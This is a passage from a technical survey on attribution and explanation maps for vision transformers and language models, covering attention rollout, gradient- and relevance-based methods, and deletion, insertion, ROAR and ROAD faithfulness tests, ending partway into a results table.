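In some transformers, a few background tokens lose almost all information about their own patches. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that large models reuse tokens from uniform areas, such as empty sky, to store information about the whole image. These tokens have unusually long vectors and often receive a lot of attention. As a result, a map from a late layer can show bright spots on a blank wall. The spots may correctly show which tokens the network used, but those tokens hold little information about the wall.

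*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with more models. It confirmed that in the largest version of DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, tokens with very long vectors were about 2.5 times as likely as others to come from areas with little information. But it also found such tokens in several small models, so size alone does not explain them. In another version of DINOv2, a token attracted a lot of attention without having a long vector, so filtering out long vectors would not clean up every attention map. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) uses a stricter criterion and calls a background patch "rogue" if the CLS token attends to it more in the final layer than to any patch of the object.

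Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few empty tokens, called registers, for the model to use as storage. This made the attention maps much cleaner, but Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, showed that a clean map can also be misleading. They compared four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the two smaller models, the CLS token took most of its final-layer information from the patches. In the two larger ones, with 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, it relied more on the registers.

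Lappe and Giese then let the final CLS token attend to only the patches or only the registers. With patches alone, the output of the smaller models hardly changed, but the larger models classified poorly. For one image, the part of the output that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the whole output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The attention map over the patches looked tidy, but the part of the calculation it showed had little to do with the result.

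The registers must have got their information from the patches in earlier layers. A final-layer map leaves out that transfer, which is a good reason to trace the information through all layers. Removing the registers would not fix this, since Lappe and Giese found that the CLS token can also store information from earlier layers and carry it forward.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows information by multiplying the attention matrices of all layers. It averages each layer's matrix over the heads and mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the content that each token keeps:

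$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)} .$$

Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much of final token $i$ came from each original token. To make a map, one takes the row of the CLS token, drops its first entry and arranges the rest in a grid.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to see the effect. Let the attention matrices be

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

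Averaging each with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & 0.44 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the classifier reads the first token. According to the last layer's attention, this token takes 80% of its information from itself and 20% from the second token. Rollout puts the second token's share at 44%, because layer 1 had already mixed much of the second token's information into the first.

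These percentages are rough estimates. The factor of ½ is a fixed assumption about how much a token keeps in each layer, regardless of how much it actually keeps. Rollout also ignores the values $v_j$, so a token that receives much attention but passes on a vector near zero still gets a high score. Because the formula doesn't include the class, rollout gives the same map for "dog" and "cat" when a picture contains both.

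### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradients can bring in the class. A common approach multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, drops negative products and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$E^{(l)} = \frac1H \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_h^{(l)}} \odot A_h^{(l)}\Big).$$

If the CLS token gives a dog patch and a cat patch an attention weight of 0.4 each, and the gradients for the class "dog" are 2 and −1, the dog patch scores 0.8 and the cat patch's −0.4 is set to 0. The map can use a single layer's $E^{(l)}$, the sum over several layers, or the product of the matrices $I + E^{(l)}$, as in rollout. An influential 2021 variant by Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiplies the gradients by relevance from LRP instead of by the attention weights.

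They also compared their method with Grad-CAM, but Wall and colleagues point out that this baseline was a version they had improvised on the last attention layer. The comparison therefore covers Grad-CAM only at that layer, and a different layer might have given better or worse results.

### BiCAM and the late layers

BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced, uses only the last eight of a ViT's 12 layers and keeps negative scores. At each layer, patch $i$ gets the score

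$$M_i = \sum_h \alpha_{h,i}\,\big(v_{h,i} \cdot w_h\big),$$

where $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the attention that the CLS token gives to the patch in head $h$, $v_{h,i}$ is the patch token's value, and $w_h$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the CLS token receives from that head. Unlike rollout, the formula takes into account what a patch token passes on. BiCAM adds up the eight maps without multiplying matrices.

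BiCAM does not trace the information in a token back to the patches it came from. If the sky token in layer 8 holds information about the bird, BiCAM assigns the relevance to the sky, whereas rollout is meant to pass it back to the bird. BiCAM's sum over layers also counts the same evidence again at each layer it passes through, as Winsor-CAM's does.

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with three other methods on ViT-B/16. AG-CAM, an earlier method, weights attention by gradients in all layers. The removal score is the difference between the results of two tests, one that deletes the lowest-ranked patches first and one that deletes the highest-ranked first. A higher score is better.

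| Method | ImageNet: overlap with object, % | ImageNet: removal score | VOC 2012: overlap with object, % | VOC 2012: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 36.0 | 0.27 | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 20.3 | 0.34 | 16.8 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 52.1 | 0.37 | 35.6 | 0.43 |
| BiCAM | 54.2 | 0.38 | 37.0 | 0.46 |

Rollout did worst on VOC 2012, where the test photographs contained several classes, as expected, since it cannot tell classes apart. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is much smaller. Chefer and colleagues' method had low overlap on ImageNet partly because its maps were small. Of the area it marked, 91% lay on the object, but it marked only 22% of the object.

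The experiment that varied the number of layers is more informative about depth, because the method stayed the same:

| Layers used (VOC 2012) | Overlap with object, % | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 28.4 | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 37.0 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 20.9 | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 14.9 | 0.350 |

Su and Luo chose eight layers because this gave the highest overlap, and they say that the earliest four add noise. But using all 12 did slightly better in the removal test. The early layers may add scores on patches that lie outside the object but that the model still used. Using the last layer alone did poorly on both measures.

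Another setting, how much BiCAM softens the attention weights, affects the overlap even more. Weights of 90% and 10%, for example, become 75% and 25%. When Su and Luo kept the original weights, which the network used to make its prediction, the overlap fell from 37.0% to 10.5%, while the removal score fell only from 0.463 to 0.447. Softening the weights more than BiCAM normally does raised the removal score to 0.490 but reduced the overlap to 20.6%. Su and Luo tuned these settings on VOC 2012, which they also used for some of their main results, so BiCAM's small lead there may be partly due to tuning.

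A different kind of experiment also suggests that the evidence is spread over several layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained simpler substitutes for a transformer's MLPs and used them to estimate how much each layer contributed to later ones. The CLS token drew on many earlier layers, whereas the MLP output for a patch token depended mostly on its own layer. Keeping the four highest-scoring of 12 layers was enough to recover the original accuracy. This supports leaving out some layers, but not choosing layers by depth alone.

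### Relevance propagation through attention

LRP can trace the class score through all layers without counting it repeatedly if every step has a rule that preserves the total. The basic rule covers weighted sums with fixed weights, but in attention both the weights and the values depend on the image. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 12, Input×Gradient credits each factor with the full product of 6, as it did for $x_1x_2$.

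AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each factor half the relevance, here 3 and 3. It uses a linear approximation for the softmax, the function that makes the attention weights sum to 1, and passes relevance unchanged through the normalisation steps. A patch can therefore receive relevance both for supplying information and for influencing where the attention goes, neither of which rollout measures directly.

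*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttnLRP still loses some relevance at the input. In many transformers, the first layer receives the sum of a patch's content $E_i$ and its position vector $P_i$. Suppose one entry of this sum has a content part of 3, a position part of 1 and a relevance of 8. The basic rule assigns 6 to the content and 2 to the position, so a method that reports only the content's relevance loses the 2. Input×Gradient had a similar gap because it left out the biases.

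Positional LRP keeps both the content and position parts of the relevance. Some models, including many language models, encode position at every layer by rotating the vectors used to compute attention, so the method collects positional relevance at each of these layers. It performed better than AttnLRP in tests on images and text. However, the final map adds up only the positive entries of the two parts, so its scores no longer sum to the class score, even though the propagation preserved the total. The map also combines the relevance of a patch's position with that of its content, and the two may need separate maps.

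AttnLRP has no rules for merging patches or restricting attention to small windows, as hierarchical transformers such as Swin do. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that using ordinary gradients for these steps can make the total relevance fall to zero or grow several times over. The maps may still peak on the object, so a localisation test would not reveal the error.

HiLRP breaks these networks into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two quantities that depend on the input, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Each has a rule that preserves relevance. Merging four patches, for example, means joining their vectors and applying a linear map, so it needs no separate rule. On EfficientViT, which replaces standard attention with a form that needs less computation, HiLRP scored 0.97 in the pointing game and competing methods scored 0.55, though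 centred objects can inflate such scores.

Nishankar and colleagues put more weight on preserving the total. This helps catch calculation mistakes, but it is not enough to make a map faithful, because a rule that always gave the whole class score to the top left patch would also preserve the total. The case for AttnLRP and its successors depends on whether the rules divide relevance sensibly at each step, and the even split of a product is a convention, much like the choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients.

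### The audit of industrial inspection

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, proposed that an attribution method works best if it uses the internal quantities the model uses to reach its decision. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers and paired each with its supposedly natural method: Grad-CAM at the final spatial layer for a ResNet18, a DenseNet121 and a small Swin, and attention rollout for a small ViT.

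In a deletion test, where lower is better, the ViT with rollout scored 0.211 and the other three network-method pairs scored 0.432 to 0.525. The pairs differ in network, method, layer and resolution at once. The wafer images are 64×64 pixels, and the ViT's map has 16×16 cells, but the Swin's has only 2×2. A 2×2 map could not isolate a small defect even if it were perfectly faithful.

Jia and colleagues therefore also compared several methods on the same ViT:

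| Order in which pixels were deleted | Layers used | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | All 12 | 0.211 |
| Attention from the CLS token | Last | 0.367 |
| Grad-CAM | Last | 0.492 |
| Random | None | 0.480 |

The scores for Grad-CAM and random order come from one training run, and those for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over three runs. Because the latter two methods use the same kind of information, the difference of 0.156 between their scores is reasonable evidence that including more layers helped.

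The difference of 0.125 between last-layer attention and Grad-CAM may come from the layer where Grad-CAM was applied, although the researchers attribute it to the method. The ViT's Grad-CAM map in their illustrated example is blank, and a blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored close to random. The map could be blank because of the zero gradients at the end of a transformer with a CLS token. If so, a map from an earlier layer might have done much better, but the researchers did not try one. The audit therefore gives some evidence about the number of layers, but it does not separate the choice of method from the choice of layer.

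The ranking of the pairs also changed under other conditions. When the researchers blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ViT with rollout went from best to second worst. On MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects, the ViT with rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairs, although its maps overlapped most with the real defects. RISE, which needs no access to the layers, beat every natural pairing on the wafers but only the ViT with rollout on the photographs. Matching the method to the architecture is a sensible starting point, but these results don't support it as a rule.

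### Word pieces and hidden layers in language models

The choice of layer matters in language models as it does with images. The model turns each word piece into a token at the embedding layer, and attention then mixes the tokens. Scores at a hidden layer explain only the layers above it, while scores at the embedding layer explain the whole network, and each score belongs to one word piece. In "river bank", the token for "bank" may soon contain information from "river", so a high hidden-layer score for "bank" may partly reflect "river".

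Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients at every layer of a model that generates text by filling in masked words over many steps. As a baseline, they used the same layer's activations when the prompt is masked. At every layer, the scores sum to the change in the model's score for its answer when the prompt is unmasked, so the choice of layer affects only how that total is divided between positions. At the embedding layer, the prompt tokens receive all of it. In deeper layers, the answer's tokens can also receive a share, because their activations already contain information from the prompt.

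In one hand-picked example, the model had to decide whether "channel" had the same meaning in two sentences, one of which mentioned the English Channel. The word "France" counted against the correct answer in the shallowest layers but in favour of it by the middle ones. In a reasoning task, the share of positive attribution on the facts needed for the answer rose towards the later layers. Both results show that a word's attribution can change with the layer, but they do not measure how much embedding-layer and hidden-layer maps typically differ.

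The choice of attribution method can matter as much at hidden layers as at the input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored attention heads and MLPs instead of word pieces and measured how well the top-scoring ones preserved the model's behaviour. It reports nearly equal results for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient on four grammar tasks. But on four arithmetic tasks, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while Input×Gradient scored 0.14 each time.

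Using attention weights as a guide takes less computation, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that earlier attention-based methods were accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) uses two steps to connect a hidden token with the words that went into it, attributing from the output to the hidden layer and then from there to the embeddings. *DePass* (2025) instead works forwards. It splits every hidden token into one part for each input word piece and carries the parts through the layers, so a score at any depth comes with an estimate of which words it belongs to.

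## Tests that remove parts of the input

If a map correctly shows what a model used, removing the parts with high attribution scores should lower the class score more than removing other parts. Researchers can check this without annotations by editing the input and running the model again. However, they have to replace the removed pixels with something, and the replacement also affects the model's output.

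### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that many papers now report. The deletion test replaces the pixels of an image step by step, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the model's probability for the class after each step. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. If $p_s$ is the probability after $s$ of $n$ equal steps, the area is

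$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{p_{s-1}+p_s}{2}.$$

Some researchers also delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case a good map keeps the probability high for as long as possible.

Suppose a photograph has four patches, and maps A and B rank them differently. The table shows the probability after each deletion, first with the deleted patches replaced by grey ones and then by blurred ones.

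| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, grey | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Map B, grey | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Map A, blurred | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Map B, blurred | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Map A scores better with grey filling and map B with blurred filling, although the model, the photograph and the maps are the same. Replacing A's first patch with grey lowers the probability by 0.3, but blurring the patch lowers it by only 0.1. The patch may contain evidence that survives blurring, such as the colour of water, or the grey square itself may have disrupted the prediction, and the curves would look the same under either explanation.

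A map can also do worse in a removal test because it measures something other than how much each input contributes to the score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point with a linear model. For example, suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 1 and 5, so the inputs contribute 3 and 5 to a score of 8. The gradient ranks the first input higher, and setting the inputs to zero in that order lowers the score from 8 to 5 to 0. Input×Gradient ranks the second input higher, so the score falls from 8 to 3 to 0. The gradient map does worse because the score falls less at the first step, even though the map gives the score's exact sensitivity to each input.

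### How the filling affects the model

Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion. They chose blur for insertion because it avoids sharp outlines, having noticed that a classifier can classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion, blurring small regions did too little, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. This is a doubtful reason for choosing a filling, because the filling that disrupts the classifier most isn't necessarily the one that best isolates the effect of losing evidence.

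Researchers still differ in how they fill the removed parts of the input. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the mean colour of the dataset for both tests, and *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses blurring for both. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses a more careful protocol. It sets mean-colour filling as the main test in advance, then repeats the comparison with blurred filling.

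The underlying problem is that models are trained on complete images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions had little to do with the original content, even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

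They then checked whether a removal test could be used to identify good maps under these conditions. They made the maps with LIME, which switches regions of an image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results. For the ResNet-50, they compared its own maps with those of a network with the same architecture from another training run, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. Removing the top regions changed the predictions at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test could not separate the model's own maps from random ones and was not a valid measure of faithfulness.

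Vision transformers can avoid this problem because one can leave out the tokens of the removed patches instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did so, removing patches according to the transformer's own maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by using maps from the same kind of transformer trained separately. Maps from a ResNet and random maps had little effect, as one would expect if the test works. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers still classify correctly after discarding tokens. However, an image with missing tokens is still unusual for a model trained on complete images, and convolutional networks have no tokens to leave out.

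For those networks, the alternative is to fill the removed regions more realistically. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to repaint the removed regions of microscope images of tissue. The result looks natural, but the generator's behaviour affects the score. It may recreate the missing object from its surroundings or add something that counts as evidence for another class.

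Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared 40 ways of removing regions, with fillings that ranged from mean colour to the output of diffusion models. They removed regions at random and measured how long the model kept its original prediction, treating a filling as unreliable if it changed the prediction quickly. On average, this measure varied by 0.188 with the filling, 0.074 with the number of regions, 0.055 with the model and 0.037 with the shape of the regions. The effect of the filling also depended on how the model was trained. Of two ResNet-50s, only the one trained on heavily altered images stayed confident when large parts of the image were plain colour. No filling is therefore neutral for every network, and how an edited photograph looks to a person does not reliably predict how a network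 will treat it.

The order of removal can reverse the ranking as well. In one of their comparisons, the three methods came out as follows, best first:

| Filling | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of random training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

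Anyone who wanted to promote Integrated Gradients or LRP could find a defensible setting in which that method scores best. Blücher and colleagues propose using the area between the two curves, which they call the symmetric relevance gain. Filling in the removed parts damages the image in both removal orders, so taking the difference cancels much of that effect. This measure gave consistent rankings across all 40 strategies, which is useful in a benchmark but doesn't show that the rankings are correct.

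### Retraining after the removal

Another solution is to retrain the network on altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information was still in the images, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

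Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), applies this to attribution maps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still dropped quickly as inputs were removed, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 useless inputs were gone, as it should.

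The results for real maps were sobering. This is the accuracy on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining:

| Order of removal | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 |
| Edge filter that ignores the model | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4 |

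The three basic methods did worse than random, and the pattern was similar on bird and food photographs. Guided backpropagation was slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed, but it lost this advantage as more were removed. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random. Both start from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores of the copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, mostly failed to beat random. Squaring the scores in a single map helped a little, which suggests that strongly negative scores also mark important pixels.

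One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the maps describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That seems right, but steady accuracy is much weaker evidence that the removed pixels were uninformative to the original network. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map marks the tag, and ROAR removes it from every horse picture. The new network then learns to recognise the horse itself, accuracy hardly changes, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant inputs can hide an effect, so they remove pixels at several levels to reveal a sharp drop once all the redundant inputs are gone. This would not help the map of the tag, which could score well only by also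 marking the horse that the original model ignored.

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label a set of pixels contains, which is related to, but different from, what a given model used. It evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it cannot check a single map. It also takes a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all.

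### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also introduces a new error. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a task where a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. But the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the painted area, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map looks worthless.

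They write the effect in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third term compensates for the second, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the filled image, for example when every removed pixel has the same colour.

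The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. This may partly explain why basic methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

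They fill in the removed pixels in a way that is hard to spot. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of $\tfrac16$ for the four direct ones and $\tfrac1{12}$ for the diagonal ones, plus a little noise. If the direct neighbours have the value 60 and the diagonal ones 90, the pixel gets $4 \times 60/6 + 4 \times 90/12 = 70$ before noise. When some neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.

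Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods in two ways, by removing the most relevant pixels first and by removing the least relevant first. When they filled the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01 after retraining. Filling the pixels by interpolation raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly redundant, because the rankings with and without retraining now correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. They therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias), which took 33 seconds to evaluate one method instead of 3,903.

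Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version was the worst under ROAR when the most relevant pixels were removed first. With interpolation, it was the best whether the most or least relevant pixels were removed first. Mask leakage may therefore partly explain SmoothGrad's poor result in the original ROAR study, though this reversal comes from CIFAR-10, which that study did not use.

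ROAD doesn't retrain the model, so it takes less computation and avoids the objection that a retrained model is a different model. But it depends on how well a simple average can replace missing content. The average works well for a single pixel and poorly in the middle of a large gap. Some inconsistencies between the two removal orders also remain. Rong and colleagues suggest that these may be appropriate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding relevant ones.

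### The breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much these choices matter in a medical application. Its classifier sorts MRI volumes of single breasts into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". A vision transformer processes each slice of a volume, and a second transformer combines the slices. The data came from a public challenge, with 792 volumes for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57%.

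The researchers compared seven attribution methods and removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness, which was extreme black, extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked the patch inside the transformer so that no other token could attend to it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

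| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM (gradient-weighted attention) | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black filling, all the methods are about as good as random, and HiResCAM is nominally worse. The extreme black lay outside the range of any test scan, so it probably ruined the prediction whichever patches it covered. The random score of 0.355 supports this, because it is not far above one third, the average probability that a model ignoring its input would give the three classes. With attention masking, random removal does much less harm, and the methods' scores differ clearly from its score.

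The paper emphasises that the ranking of the methods changed with the filling. The change at the top of the ranking is a weak result, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places by margins well within their confidence intervals. The more important change is that no method appears to work with the black filling, while several appear to work with attention masking.

Other test choices also affected the ranking. Gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead when the researchers counted only the first 30% of the removal, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion. HiResCAM was among the weaker methods on deletion but came third on insertion, scoring 0.583, compared with 0.637 for Grad-CAM and 0.505 for the random baseline.

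Whether a map was specific to one class had the largest effect. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, while gradient-based maps are made for one class, which gives them an advantage in a test that measures that class's probability. For a fair comparison, the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than the 0.407 of simple last-layer attention. The researchers infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from using the class rather than from a better mechanism. Taking absolute gradients also changes the method in other ways, which may explain some of the worsening.

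The study recommends using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific and class-independent maps separately, and running such a test before anyone interprets a map clinically. It also warns against judging a map's quality by its clinical plausibility, because most class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed widely. This advice is sensible, although the evidence comes from one task and one model. The figures also need some care, because the paper's two tables give different deletion scores for a further method, GMAR, under attention masking (0.412 and 0.445).

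### New scores proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 start from the observation that worthless maps can score well. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) examines Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the model loses. Kim and colleagues used this measure for their Gaussian upsampling. A map that scores every pixel 1 leaves the image intact and gets a perfect result. Researchers have tried to prevent this by combining Average Drop with a penalty for large maps, but Domeniconi and colleagues got around the penalty with a map that gives every pixel the value 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. The model receives a dimmed but complete photograph, and the map counts as only half full. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this uninformative map scored about as well as real ones.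 ROAD correctly gave it a low score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left Average Drop out of their own evaluation because of a published criticism.

ROAD has a different limitation because it uses only the order of the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised all the values of a map to the power of ⅛, the map spread over most of the image, but its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their own score, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC is the harmonic mean of the ROAD score, the share of the map that is empty, and the similarity between the map and a new one computed from the masked image.

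ARCC was tested on networks trained to recognise simple shapes on busy backgrounds that carried no information about the class, with the shape taken as the correct map. ARCC agreed with this standard better than the other scores did, but on a second artificial dataset it was no better than ROAD alone. The shape standard somewhat favours ARCC, because comparing a map with a small shape also rewards compact maps. On real photographs, a compact map can be the wrong one. If a boat classifier relies on water that fills half the picture, ARCC gives the faithful map a lower score because of its size.

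The same preference affects RefineCAM, the layer method they propose, which multiplies the map from an early layer by those from all later layers. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, RefineCAM raised ARCC from 0.37 to 0.51 on a ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on a small Swin. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to shrink a map, which by itself improves one of ARCC's three parts. The baseline was also the map from the earliest layer, where such maps are known to be poor, rather than the usual map from the final layer.

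Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, likewise reward small maps. Their score, MSI, tests whether the model can still classify the image from the highlighted part alone and whether it fails on the rest, then subtracts the share of the image that is highlighted. They show two maps of the same handwritten digit, one tight and one far too large. The deletion and insertion scores of the two maps barely differ, but their MSI scores differ clearly. They also point out that deletion unfairly penalises a map that marks one of several sufficient regions. Occlusion has the same problem with a boat recognisable by either its hull or its sail.

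The evidence that MSI measures faithfulness is thin. Singh and colleagues mostly argue that it agrees with intuition and gives larger differences, but larger differences aren't necessarily more correct. MSI still blacks out parts of the image, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs. It also needs a threshold for what counts as highlighted, and they recommend choosing the value that gives the highest score. Their own attribution method scores 0.582 on the digits, compared with 0.128 for the best of five competitors, but they trained their method on an approximation of the score.

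Some tests for language models remove information from each word piece in proportion to its score, so they remove more for a map with many high scores than for a map with few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information, so that high scores overall don't by themselves help or hurt a map. In image tests, the arrangement of the removed pixels causes a similar problem.

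### Coarse maps, fine maps and the choice of layer

A deletion test removes pixels in very different patterns for a map from a 7×7 final layer and a map of the input. In a 224×224 image, each cell of the 7×7 grid covers about 1,000 pixels. The first 2% of the test therefore removes roughly one connected patch for the late map, and perhaps 1,000 scattered pixels for the input map. Part of the difference between their scores comes from these deletion patterns rather than from what the maps show about the model.

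*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* reports an experiment that isolates the effect of scattering the deleted pixels. In ordinary deletion tests on ImageNet photographs, methods that mark isolated pixels, such as the gradient, beat methods that mark connected areas, such as Grad-CAM. Even random deletion lowered the score quickly at first. The researchers then took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and deleted them in random order, which scattered the deletions within the region Grad-CAM had chosen. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's own order or random deletion over the whole image. So both the region and the scattering matter, and a fine-grained map can win a deletion test partly because its top-ranked pixels are scattered.

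Insertion has the opposite bias. A few thousand scattered pixels on a blurred canvas show very little, whereas a connected patch can show a dog's face. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives scores for both tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | ResNet50: deletion | ResNet50: insertion | EfficientNet: deletion | EfficientNet: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
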